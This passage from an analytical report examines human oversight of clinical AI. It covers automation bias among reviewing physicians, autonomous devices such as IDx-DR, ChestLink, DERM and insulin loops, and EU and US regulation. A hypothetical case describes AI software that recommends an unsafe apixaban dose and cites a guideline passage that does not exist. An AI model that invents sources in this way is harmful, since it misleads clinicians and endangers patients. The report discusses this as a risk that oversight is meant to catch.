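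The experiments support the critics' claim that a signature is an unreliable safeguard, but not the stronger claim that doctors catch nothing. The conditions for meaningful oversight are meant to specify when a review is likely to work, and another of Xu's hypothetical cases shows why each condition matters.

An 82-year-old patient who weighs 58 kg needs apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. The patient's creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is 1.7 mg/dL. The prescribing information calls for a reduced dose if a patient meets at least two of these three criteria: age 80 or over, weight of 60 kg or less, and creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL or more. This patient meets all three. AI software recommends the full dose and cites a guideline passage that doesn't exist. A hurried physician approves the order, and the patient has a severe bleed.

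The physician had the patient's data but no reliable information about the dose. Xu argues that a language model's explanation of its answer is more output from the same model and can be as wrong as the answer. A reviewer therefore needs the underlying record and the source itself, in a form she can check quickly. AMIA also wants clinicians to know what the software's training data and limits are.

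*Competence* means knowing both the medicine and how the software fails. The physician might have known the dosing rule but not that language models invent citations. AMIA points out that clinicians spend years training in medicine, not computation. The course that physicians took before the trial in Pakistan did not fully protect them from being misled by AI errors. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it is unknown whether the course helped.

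Reviewers need enough time to check the AI's recommendation as well as read it. A physician might need two minutes to open the prescribing information, and can't do that if the schedule allows fifteen seconds for each order.

*Authority* depends partly on how hard it is to say no, as in Toro-Tobon's example of the thyroid nodule. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. If approving the apixaban order takes one click and rejecting it requires a form, the hospital is encouraging approval.

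Finally, reviewers should not show a *pattern of automatic acceptance*. Even when the other conditions are met and reviewers could catch an error, they may not do so. To find out whether they do, a hospital has to test them with advice it knows is wrong.

The most reliable protection against the apixaban order would have been a hard stop that applied the three dosing criteria, rather than a better reviewer. It would have blocked the order every time, as long as the record was correct. Human review is more useful for problems that nobody can write a rule for in advance.

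Price draws a similar conclusion about where to use clinicians. According to The Regulatory Review, he wants hospitals to give clinicians clear and limited roles for now, with training and support. In the long run, he wants regulators to require tests of how AI performs with minimal clinician oversight, followed by spot checks of random samples. This would at least produce evidence about the software itself, which experiments on reviewers can't. Competent humans would still have to judge the samples.

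### Remedies and the evidence for them

One popular proposal is for doctors to record their own judgment before they see the AI's. In principle, this makes their first answer independent and gives the hospital a record of whether they changed it after seeing the AI's. The dermatology physicians did this, but still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where they had been right and CORA was wrong. The study had no group that saw CORA's answer first, so recording a judgment first may still have reduced the number of these errors.

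A randomised trial by Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion before giving their own with doctors who gave theirs first. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors using the AI in either order diagnosed better than doctors using conventional resources, but the combination wasn't clearly better than the AI alone. This doesn't settle which order is safer, because overall accuracy can improve even if doctors catch fewer of the AI's errors. A doctor who has to work out every renewal herself before opening the AI's draft saves almost no time, so judging first makes most sense for a small number of dangerous decisions.

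Limits on workload are easy to justify but have little direct evidence. *Stuck on Suggestions* gives them some support, because it found that time pressure makes automation bias more severe. But the physicians in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per case and still did much worse with flawed advice. Limits may therefore be necessary for good review but not sufficient.

Override rates are easy to track, but a high rate is as hard to interpret as a low one. A high rate may come from reviewers making unnecessary changes, as the AMIE study suggests. Reviewers in that study saw a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they read, yet their edits did not reliably improve the result. Hospitals would learn more by measuring separately how often reviewers reject wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

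Hospitals can measure how often a reviewer catches AI errors by planting errors in some drafts. Trials show that this works as a measurement, but no published trial appears to have tested whether doctors become more vigilant when they know that some drafts are fakes. A precise estimate requires many planted errors. If a reviewer catches 6 of 10, her true catch rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If she catches 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Planting 100 errors takes around five months at one fake draft per working day. The fakes should cover different kinds of error, and the system must ensure that no approved fake reaches a pharmacy.

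Warning reviewers when to be suspicious is the remedy with the most direct evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) report a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six fictitious patients. All the physicians could consult six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a score and a traffic light for each recommendation. The score was the average of ratings from three language models from different families.

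The group with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benefit could be substantial or small, and the trial can't show whether it came from the benchmark figure or the traffic light. The method also depends on the other models recognising the error. If all three make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the physician sees a green light beside a wrong diagnosis and might trust that diagnosis more than if there had been no light.

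## Devices and diagnostic systems that already act alone

Regulators let some medical software act without a clinician's approval years before chatbots could interview patients. An eye test used in US primary care has produced results on its own since 2018, and insulin pumps have adjusted doses automatically for about as long.

The diagnostic systems act alone mainly when they find nothing wrong. A specialist examines patients the software flags for possible disease and can correct a false alarm, but a patient whose disease it misses goes home without further review. The most important number is therefore how often a negative result is wrong, which depends on both how good the software is and how common the disease is among the people tested.

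### Diabetic eye screening

IDx-DR, which Digital Diagnostics now sells as LumineticsCore, looks for diabetic retinopathy, a retinal disease that can cause blindness. Clinic staff photograph both eyes, and within seconds the software reports that the patient has more than mild retinopathy, that the patient doesn't, or that the photographs are too poor to judge. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* explains that the result goes straight into the health record and no specialist has to read the images.

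The FDA authorised the system in April 2018, based partly on a trial at ten primary care sites. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports that the trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy. The staff who ran the software had never photographed an eye and received four hours of training. Certified photographers then took wider, three-dimensional pictures and scans of the same eyes, and expert readers in Wisconsin graded them without seeing the software's results. IDx, the company that developed the system, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor prevented the company from accessing the software until the data were final.

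Of the 819 participants with usable results, 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software caught 173 of them, including all 16 with the most advanced form of the disease, and correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 participants. After statistical adjustment, its sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition that it catches) was 87.2%, and its specificity (the share of patients without it that it clears) was 90.7%. The 25 patients it missed made up about 4% of its 581 all-clears. That share would probably be lower in an ordinary clinic, because the trial deliberately recruited extra patients with poorly controlled diabetes.

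The system's estimated sensitivity exceeded its 85% target, as Abràmoff and colleagues report, but the confidence interval runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, and the formal test only required the system to beat 75%. An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. The lower figure in clinics probably reflects both less experienced photographers and a stricter standard of comparison, since the expert readers could see more than twice as much of the retina.

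A system that misses one case in eight compares well with the alternatives. Earlier studies found that ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly caught between 33% and 73% of cases by the same standard. Fewer than half of people with diabetes get the recommended eye examinations.

The FDA authorised the system only for adults aged 22 or over who have diabetes and no previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The trial excluded people with blurred vision, floaters or persistent loss of sight. The software isn't a general eye examination, and it didn't flag 6 of the 11 participants with an enlarged optic cup, which can be a sign of glaucoma. A patient with a normal result may therefore wrongly conclude that her eyes are healthy.

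The manufacturer, Digital Diagnostics, accepts liability for the software by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* calls exceptional. The same paper reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes a new study that the company ran at eight primary care sites when it paired the software with a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. The new study was sensible because the original trial had tested the software with only one camera. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports that a competitor, AEYE Health, has tested its autonomous eye screening system in three trials with more than 1,200 patients.

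### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink does a similar job for chest X-rays. The Lithuanian company Oxipit launched it in 2022 with European certification, and the Swedish medical imaging company Sectra finished buying Oxipit in April 2026, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. The software looks for adult X-rays with no abnormal findings. Sectra's *Oxipit CXR Autonomous AI* says the software reports these and signs them off "without a radiologist read". Radiologists get the rest, with urgent cases first.

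The best-known test of ChestLink used 1,529 chest X-rays from Danish hospitals. Three chest radiologists decided which were abnormal (HealthDay, *AI Has High Sensitivity for Abnormal Chest Radiographs*, 2023). ChestLink caught 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, compared with 72.3% for the hospitals' original reports (Diagnostic Imaging, *Autonomous AI Shows Nearly 27 Percent Higher Sensitivity than Radiology Reports*).

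ChestLink's sensitivity is impressive, but its all-clears were less reliable than that figure suggests. Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026) report in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* that it missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays and cleared 120 of 429 normal ones. About one in 13 of the 130 X-rays it cleared was therefore abnormal. Only one of the ten misses was critical, a faint sign of pneumonia.

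The error rate was so high because 72% of these hospital X-rays were abnormal. If only 5% had been, and the software had performed just as well, roughly one all-clear in 600 would have been wrong. Routine check-ups of healthy people are therefore a much better use for it. A clinic in Kaunas, Lithuania, uses ChestLink this way for employees and drivers, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract*.

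The Danish result also suggests a modest saving in work. The software could have correctly reported 7.8% of all X-rays, whereas Oxipit advertises that it can handle 15% to 40% of daily reporting. The share would be higher where more patients are healthy.

Vasilev and colleagues, who reviewed 11 studies of software for sorting chest X-rays, rate the Danish study at high risk of bias. They conclude that such systems are ready for clinical practice, which seems too confident. The only large study under real-world conditions was their own. Their table lists no false alarms for its software among 315,201 normal X-rays, which is hard to believe without independent confirmation. In another study, software sorted nearly all of a million X-rays automatically but missed a third of the abnormal ones.

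Counting misses without considering their severity may also make the software look better than it is. In a later study of an AI tool for chest X-rays, the AI made more critical misses than radiologists when researchers set it to a similar overall sensitivity. Louis Plesner, who also led the Danish study, said in AuntMinnie's *Can AI help rule out ‘unremarkable’ chest x-rays?* that radiologists probably did better because, unlike the AI, they consider the patient's clinical situation when they interpret an image.

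Oxipit starts each deployment by running ChestLink on the hospital's own past X-rays. Sectra recommends the autonomous mode for hospitals that already use a semi-autonomous one, but it lists no requirement for a second reader after the switch. ChestLink has a page of daily summaries of the cases it reported alone, according to AuntMinnie's *Oxipit secures CE Mark for autonomous imaging AI*. A summary can't reveal a missed tumour, so a hospital would still need radiologists to read a sample of the cleared X-rays. Because no radiologist signs the report, only the hospital and the manufacturer seem to be responsible for it.

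### Skin lesions and the second reader

DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, has made the argument about second readers public. When a general practitioner in England urgently refers a patient with a suspicious mole, trained staff photograph the mole through a magnifying lens attached to a smartphone, and DERM classifies it. If the result is benign, the patient leaves the urgent pathway with advice to keep watching the mole. Otherwise, a dermatologist reviews the images.

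The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises England's National Health Service (NHS), approved DERM in May 2025 for three years while researchers collect more evidence. NICE's *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) requires a health professional to review every case involving a patient with black or brown skin, because the main studies included almost no such patients. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left these recommendations unchanged. NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* adds that patients must give informed consent. It also says each new site should consider a second read at first and move to autonomous use once it is confident in how the system works locally.

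The British Association of Dermatologists recommended that every patient have some input from a dermatologist until better evidence exists, according to The Independent's *New AI tool to spot skin cancer to be used in NHS*. Even so, Skin Analytics (2026) announced in October 2026 that all 18 NHS trusts in South East England would start using DERM that autumn. The company said 25 trusts were already using it.

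Both sides have a case, as a rough calculation shows. NICE reports that about 6% of urgent skin referrals turn out to be cancer, so 10,000 referrals would include about 600 cancers. NICE's external assessors estimated that if DERM alone caught 95% of cancers, a second reader could raise that to about 98%, reducing the number missed from 30 to 12. NHS England expects DERM to discharge around 30% of cases, so clinicians would have to read about 3,000 all-clears to find the 18 extra cancers.

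A second read adds work beyond the reading itself. In a study at two NHS trusts, second readers overturned 40% to 50% of DERM's proposed discharges. At that rate, 1,200 to 1,500 of the 3,000 patients would go back into the queue, or roughly 65 to 85 for each extra cancer found. Some of these patients would benefit in other ways, but the second read would cancel much of the saving that justified buying the software.

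Human review found more cancers per extra appointment at a trust in North West England, where people check all of DERM's discharges. *Real-world diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence in skin cancer screening* (Earnshaw, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) followed the first 1,230 lesions. Second readers reviewed 311 that DERM had been able to classify and sent 80 for an in-person appointment. Four of those 80 were cancers that DERM had classified as benign: one squamous cell carcinoma, which can spread, and three basal cell carcinomas, which rarely do. That is one cancer for every 20 extra appointments. The readers discharged the other 231 without a biopsy, so nobody knows whether those included cancers that both DERM and the reader missed. Earnshaw and colleagues conclude that removing human review may be premature.

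Earnshaw and colleagues also found that DERM often names the wrong diagnosis in the cases it refers. Among 318 biopsied lesions, its diagnosis was exactly right 28.6% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the dermatologists. This is partly deliberate, because DERM names the most dangerous possibility when a lesion has features of several types. But a dermatologist who sees the label may give it too much weight, so the researchers suggest that DERM report only whether a lesion looks malignant, premalignant or benign.

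Skin Analytics says DERM is right 99.5% of the time when it rules out cancer. Most lesions referred urgently are benign, so a program that called every lesion benign would be right about 94% of the time. NICE's comparisons with dermatologists are more informative. In one study, DERM caught 94% of cancers and dermatologists working from photographs caught 97%. In another, DERM caught 96% and dermatologists who saw the patient caught 93.8%. NICE found no evidence that DERM is less sensitive than dermatologists, but neither study was designed to show that the two are equivalent.

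The largest recent test of discharge without review covered 8,391 patients at two hospital sites. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026), which does not name the software, reports that 86% of patients consented to an autonomous decision. After exclusions, the software discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other. False negatives were rare, and the researchers found no adverse outcomes in the available follow-up, though some slow-growing skin cancers could appear later.

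DERM's scope has limits that resemble hard stops. It can't assess children, lesions on the palms or soles, or lesions hidden by hair, and about a quarter of the lesions on the urgent pathway are ineligible. In June 2026, its maker, Skin Analytics, launched DERM Zero, which works from an ordinary smartphone photograph and could move the test into pharmacies (Skin Analytics, 2026). NICE's approval covers DERM only within specialist services that assess photographs, and NICE notes that accuracy depends on trained staff taking good pictures. The NHS results therefore don't show how well a pharmacy version would work.

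### Insulin every five minutes

An automated insulin system treats the patient as well as taking measurements. People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, so they have to take it, in amounts that change through the day. A sensor under the skin measures glucose, typically every five minutes. A controller predicts where the level is heading and sets a pump to deliver more insulin, less, or none. The next readings reflect the effect of earlier doses, and the controller adjusts again. Engineers call this a *closed loop*. Most systems are "hybrid", meaning the user still enters meals, because injected insulin works too slowly to keep up with the rise in glucose after eating.

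Requiring a doctor to approve each adjustment would defeat the device's purpose. The device makes up to 288 adjustments a day, so at 30 seconds each, one patient would need up to 2.4 hours of a doctor's time every day, much of it at night. If approval took 20 minutes, the correction would be for a glucose level the patient no longer had. The doctor would also see the same sensor reading as the controller, and so would seldom have a reason to disagree. The loop is safe largely because each change is small and the next one comes soon.

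Supervision has to happen at other points. A clinician prescribes the system, approves its initial settings and later reviews the stored readings. The device limits how much insulin it delivers, cuts back or stops when it predicts low glucose, and sounds an alarm if the level becomes dangerous. If the sensor fails, the pump returns to a preset rate and the user takes over, doing finger-prick tests and choosing the doses. The patient, or the parent of a young child, therefore monitors the system in real time. Manual control works as a fallback because users learn to manage their diabetes by hand, but that skill could fade after years of automation.

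The FDA approved the first hybrid system, Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, in 2016 for people aged 14 and over. Stronger evidence came from a six-month randomised trial of a different system in 168 people, which Sue Brown and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2019. Average time in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% in the closed-loop group and stayed at 59% in the comparison group. Nobody in either group had severe low glucose.

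One person in the closed-loop group developed ketoacidosis, a dangerous result of having too little insulin, after the insulin tubing failed. When tubing fails, the controller can keep commanding doses that never reach the body. A sensor that reads too high leads to an unnecessary dose and may then hide the dose's effect. Because insulin cannot be removed from the body, users need alarms, a second way to measure glucose, and sugar within reach.

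### A sedation machine that still needed an anaesthetist

Sedasys, made by a Johnson & Johnson company, gave the sedative propofol to patients having a colonoscopy or a similar examination of the upper gut. The FDA approved it in 2013 for light to moderate sedation of adults who were healthy or had only mild disease. The device tracked oxygen, breathing, heart rhythm and blood pressure. It also checked responsiveness by asking the patient, through an earpiece, to squeeze a vibrating handset.

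If breathing slowed or oxygen fell, Sedasys reduced or stopped the drug, increased the oxygen supply and prompted the patient to breathe. Only a member of staff could raise the dose, so the machine's independent actions were all in the safer direction. In a trial of 1,000 patients that Daniel Pambianco and colleagues published in 2011, patients sedated with Sedasys had smaller and shorter drops in oxygen than patients whom doctors and nurses sedated with the standard drugs.

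The FDA still required an anaesthesia professional to be immediately available for help or advice. Propofol has no antidote, and within a minute or two a patient can slip from moderate sedation into sedation deep enough to stop their breathing. The machine could stop the drug and sound an alarm, but a person had to open the airway and push air into the lungs. This requirement was weaker than live monitoring, because one anaesthetist could cover several rooms, but a small clinic with no anaesthetist still couldn't use the machine.

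Johnson & Johnson stopped selling Sedasys in 2016 after poor sales. Anaesthetists had opposed it, and many doctors preferred deeper sedation than it could legally provide. Its withdrawal suggests that a fallback can cost so much that there is little reason to automate, particularly when the product's main attraction is needing fewer specialists. The withdrawal is not evidence that Sedasys was unsafe.

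Surgical robots are at a much earlier stage of acting alone. In 2025, Ji Woong Kim and colleagues reported in *Science Robotics* that a robot had clipped and cut the duct and artery of eight pig gallbladders without a surgeon's control. The organs were outside the body. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* predicts that clinical robots will advance through limited steps of this kind under supervision.

### Whether this would work for software that interviews patients

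Each of these systems has a narrow scope, a result researchers could measure, and a person or a simpler method to fall back on. They differ greatly in how quickly someone would notice a mistake in everyday use.

| System | What it decides alone | What would reveal a mistake | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | No referral is needed | The next eye test, or loss of sight | Eye specialist |
| ChestLink | The X-ray is normal | A later scan, or illness | Radiologist |
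| DERM | The patient can leave the urgent pathway | The lesion changes and the patient returns | Dermatologist |
| Automated insulin delivery | The next small dose | Glucose readings, usually within the hour | Preset rate and manual dosing |
| Sedasys | Whether to cut or stop the drug | Oxygen and breathing, within minutes | Staff in the room and an anaesthesia professional |

Scope is the first difficulty with software that interviews patients about any complaint and chooses among 50 drugs and other actions. IDx-DR takes four photographs and rejects them if they are blurred. A conversation has no equivalent check, because an answer that leaves out a cough looks the same as one from a patient without a cough.

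Testing would also be much harder. The IDx-DR trial needed about 150 people with the disease to measure the device's sensitivity adequately. If each of the 50 actions needed 150 patients for whom it was the right choice, a trial would need at least 7,500 patients, and far more in practice. Testing just one action that is right for one patient in 100 would take about 15,000 patients. A developer could group similar actions, but the average might then hide a drug that the software handles badly.

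The outcome is also harder to measure. A laboratory can settle whether a mole was cancer, but whether a patient with a headache should have had a drug, a scan or a week's wait is partly a matter of judgment. In Google's study of AMIE, the graders often disagreed with the experienced physicians who had reviewed the cases. Software that prescribes alone also lacks both of the protections found in the older systems. With the diagnostic tools, a specialist takes over before treatment begins, and with insulin, the next reading shows what the dose did. Software that prescribes alone starts the treatment itself, and its conversation with the patient ends before the effect can be seen.

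The gap is smaller for some tasks. Renewing lisinopril at the same dose involves one drug and a short list of reasons to stop, so researchers could test it much as they tested the eye system. Adjusting the dose to home blood-pressure readings resembles insulin delivery, although the feedback takes weeks. A clinic could also get some feedback on renewals by having the software ask every patient a week later about a cough, dizziness or swelling. That wouldn't help patients who don't reply, but it would reveal many errors that otherwise stay hidden.

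A clinic can't count on ordinary incident reports to do this. Morrell, Shachar and Weiss (2022), in *The oversight of autonomous artificial intelligence*, cite an FDA estimate that only 0.5% of medical device incidents are reported, and point out that patients are poorly placed to judge how well a product performed. They propose that the FDA let only the lowest-risk autonomous products operate without a physician's oversight. Practices using other autonomous products would need trained physicians and a written protocol listing which functions are switched on and off.

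The proposal assumes that a physician will be available to oversee nearly every product. That is plausible for a hospital but much less so for a service whose main justification is that its patients can't get to a doctor. Such a service would have the same problem as the small clinics that couldn't use Sedasys.

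## What regulators and legislatures require

Morrell, Shachar and Weiss wanted the FDA to require physician oversight of nearly every autonomous product. Neither the United States nor the European Union has such a general rule. The EU comes closest with its AI Act, a 2024 law covering AI in all industries, which imposes duties on both the company that makes a high-risk system and the hospital that uses it. For medical devices, those duties start in August 2028 and may change before then. US federal law mostly regulates the product and leaves medical practice to the states, so an American clinic's duties depend heavily on its state.

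### How a medical device becomes high-risk in Europe

Most medical AI becomes high-risk through Article 6(1) of the EU AI Act, which covers AI that is itself a product under one of the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. The Medical Devices Regulation, one of the listed laws, requires that assessment for nearly all software that informs diagnosis or treatment and exempts only the lowest risk class. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that recent amendments narrowed the definition of a safety component, but that definition doesn't affect software that is itself the device.

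The lisinopril software would therefore almost certainly be high-risk whether it advised the doctor, drafted the order or sent it, so the label doesn't distinguish advice from delegated action.

A system can also be high-risk because its use appears in Annex III, a list that includes emergency triage of patients. In their compliance guide for hospitals, *The EU AI Act*, Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026) cite this annex for diagnostic tools and decision support in general, but the annex's health entries are much narrower.

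The independent assessor is a *notified body*, an organisation that a national government has approved to check products. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that the notified body will check compliance with the AI Act's requirements as part of the ordinary device assessment. Notified bodies for devices have until 28 January 2028 to apply for designation under the Act, about six months before the duties begin.

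A substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the maker specified at the first assessment don't count as substantial. The maker of the renewal software could set out in advance how it would adjust the uncertainty threshold each month. US law has a similar arrangement, the predetermined change control plan. Neither arrangement removes AMIA's worry about systems that drift, because a maker can only specify the changes it expects.

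### What Article 14 requires of the maker

Article 14 deals with design. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, the text as amended in July 2026, the maker must design a high-risk system so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The maker can build the safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the hospital to carry out, or do both. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing the system must be able to:

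- understand its abilities and limits, and monitor it for malfunctions;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The safe state depends on the device. A renewal program can stop sending orders, but an insulin pump that stopped could endanger its user within hours, so its safe state is more likely to be delivering insulin at the preset rate.

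Article 14 doesn't require a clinician to approve each order. Its one rule of that type covers remote biometric identification, such as picking out a face in a crowd. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border work. The legislators wrote no similar rule for prescriptions or diagnoses. Software at A3 on Liu and Liu's scale could probably comply if its maker showed that hard stops, escalation and sampling were enough for the risk.

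A doctor who reads one order in ten the next morning arguably isn't effectively overseeing the other nine. That objection is weak for lisinopril, because the clinic can usually reverse a mistaken renewal with a phone call. It is much stronger for a clot-dissolving drug, which nobody can reverse, and it's hard to see how software that gave such a drug could satisfy Article 14 without a check beforehand. The Act gives no numbers for cases in between. Technical standards are supposed to add detail, but the law firm CMS lists delayed standards among the reasons for postponing these duties.

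The provision on automation bias looks too weak. It requires only that reviewers be able to remain aware of the bias, and training did not fully protect the physicians in the Pakistani trial. Article 9 is more promising because it requires the maker to reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and to use controls, information and training for what remains. For the apixaban order, that favours a hard stop over a warning to the physician.

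Other European laws limit what software can do alone. National law determines who may prescribe. With some exceptions, the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to fully automated decisions that significantly affect them. A service that renewed prescriptions without a clinician would probably need each patient's explicit consent and a way for patients to ask for a human decision.

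### What Article 26 requires of the hospital

Under the Act, a hospital or clinic that uses a system is its *deployer*. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the maker's instructions and to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This is close to the definition of meaningful oversight but doesn't mention time. A hospital that gave reviewers fifteen seconds per order would struggle to argue that it had supported them. Still, the article lets hospitals organise their own resources and sets no minimum.

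Hospitals must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, they must suspend its use and tell the maker or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. After a serious incident, they must immediately inform the maker, then the authorities and any importer or distributor.

The duty to suspend seems stricter than the partial suspension that Liu and Liu recommend. If a clinic found that the software was missing coughs and went back to having a doctor sign every order, the clinic would still be using the software. It could argue that prior review had removed the risk, but a careful clinic would get the authority's agreement before relying on that argument.

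Hospitals must keep the system's automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months is enough to investigate most mistaken prescription renewals. Hospitals that use software to clear chest X-rays should keep the logs for longer, because a missed tumour might not be found for a year or more.

Patients have limited rights to know when AI is used in their care. Article 26 requires hospitals to tell people when a high-risk system makes or assists a decision about them, but only if the system is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency triage but not most diagnostic devices. Since August 2026, Article 50 has also required that people know when they are talking to an AI system. A patient must therefore be told that a renewal program they chat with is AI, but might not be told that software alone read their X-ray unless national law or the hospital's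 policy requires it.

Violating the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. Dennstädt and colleagues cite an EU-commissioned study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act.

### The new dates, and the effort to move devices

The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties. The Omnibus took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I. CMS confirms that medical devices fall under the August 2028 date, which is a year later than the original Act provided. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives the same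 two dates for hospitals' duties. Guides from before the Omnibus, including the one by Dennstädt and colleagues, still give August 2026.

Devices already on sale may be exempt from the high-risk duties for longer. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes a grace period under Article 111, which generally exempts existing systems until their design changes significantly. ChestLink has been on the market since 2022, so a hospital could be using it in 2029 without these duties applying. This is a gap because older products are not necessarily safer, though device law continues to apply to them.

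It is not yet settled whether devices will stay under these duties. They are now in Section A of Annex I, where the high-risk requirements apply directly, but in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving them to Section B as part of a wider reform of device law. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that products in Section B are exempt from those requirements unless the Commission applies specific ones by a further legal act. The reform aims to get safe devices to patients faster and to make European companies more competitive, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

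The European Parliament tried to make the same change sooner, through the Omnibus, and voted for it by a large majority on 26 March 2026 (Medical Device Network, 2026). In negotiations, however, the Council, which represents national governments, succeeded in keeping both sets of rules. The industry association MedTech Europe, which wanted a single set, acknowledged that the Council's position had prevailed. The Omnibus does let the Commission limit duplicate requirements. The dispute has continued in the device reform, as Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) expected.

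On 3 December 2026, Parliament's health committee adopted its position on that reform by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove AI requirements that overlap with device law and have the Commission write rules tailored to AI devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December and would then have to negotiate with the Council. The August 2028 duties remain the law until Parliament and the Council agree on a change.

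Supporters of the move reasonably object to making device makers prove the same thing twice. But device law has no equivalent of Article 26's detailed duties for hospitals, so a straight transfer could remove the rules on who monitors the software in use. Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) argued in March that devices would keep the high-risk label but lose any meaningful obligations, and that copying the requirements into device law would not solve this. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing organisations, also warned that exemptions and fewer independent checks would create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning may still be right. The committee's request for oversight rules in health institutions would answer part of the criticism if it survives the negotiations and the rules are specific.

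### When US law treats software as a device

US federal law defines a device by its intended use, so clinical software is a device unless an exclusion applies. FDA training slides list exclusions for administrative support, healthy-lifestyle software, electronic patient records, and the storage or display of data. The fifth exclusion, for decision support, matters most to companies that sell clinical AI.

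This exclusion doesn't cover software that processes images or signals, and Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* sets out three other conditions. The software must be intended to display or analyse medical information, to support a healthcare professional or give them recommendations, and to let them independently review the basis for each recommendation so that they don't rely primarily on the software when deciding about a patient. Lawyers call software that meets all four conditions "non-device" decision support, as Cooley notes, and the FDA doesn't regulate it.

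The FDA issued its current interpretation on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the software must inform the professional's judgment and not replace or direct it. To make independent review possible, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patients it suits and the data it needs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. For the lisinopril renewal, a doctor should also be able to see the kidney test and the guideline behind the recommendation.

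This condition concerns what the maker intends and makes possible, not what doctors do afterwards. If a doctor presses "sign all" on forty well-explained recommendations, the software could still be exempt. That is probably unavoidable in a law about products, since the maker can't control the clinic's schedule. But it means the exemption is no evidence that anyone reviews the recommendations properly, and the experiments on reviewers give good reason to doubt that they always do.

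Software used for urgent decisions is also less likely to be exempt. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that the FDA now treats time-critical use as a reason a professional may be unable to review the basis for a recommendation. The agency previously considered it under a different condition, and Covington sees no change in the overall approach. The FDA still hasn't explained which decisions are time-critical. The stroke software wouldn't qualify for exemption in any case because it processes images.

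### Software that acts without a clinician

The exemption depends on a professional receiving a recommendation, being able to examine the reasons for it and then deciding. It therefore covers software that recommends a renewal but not software that sends the order. Whether it covers software that fills in the order for signature is less certain, because the FDA will consider the level of automation when it judges whether independent review is possible, according to the National Law Review.

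Software that sends orders itself doesn't qualify for the exemption just because a doctor reads the orders the next day. By then the software has already made the treatment decision, and the doctor can only correct it. A general protocol signed in advance doesn't count as the required review either.

Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption falls under the ordinary device rules, and what the maker has to show depends on the risk. Many devices need FDA clearance based on their similarity to an existing product. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use a route called De Novo, which is how IDx-DR reached the market. The riskiest devices need premarket approval.

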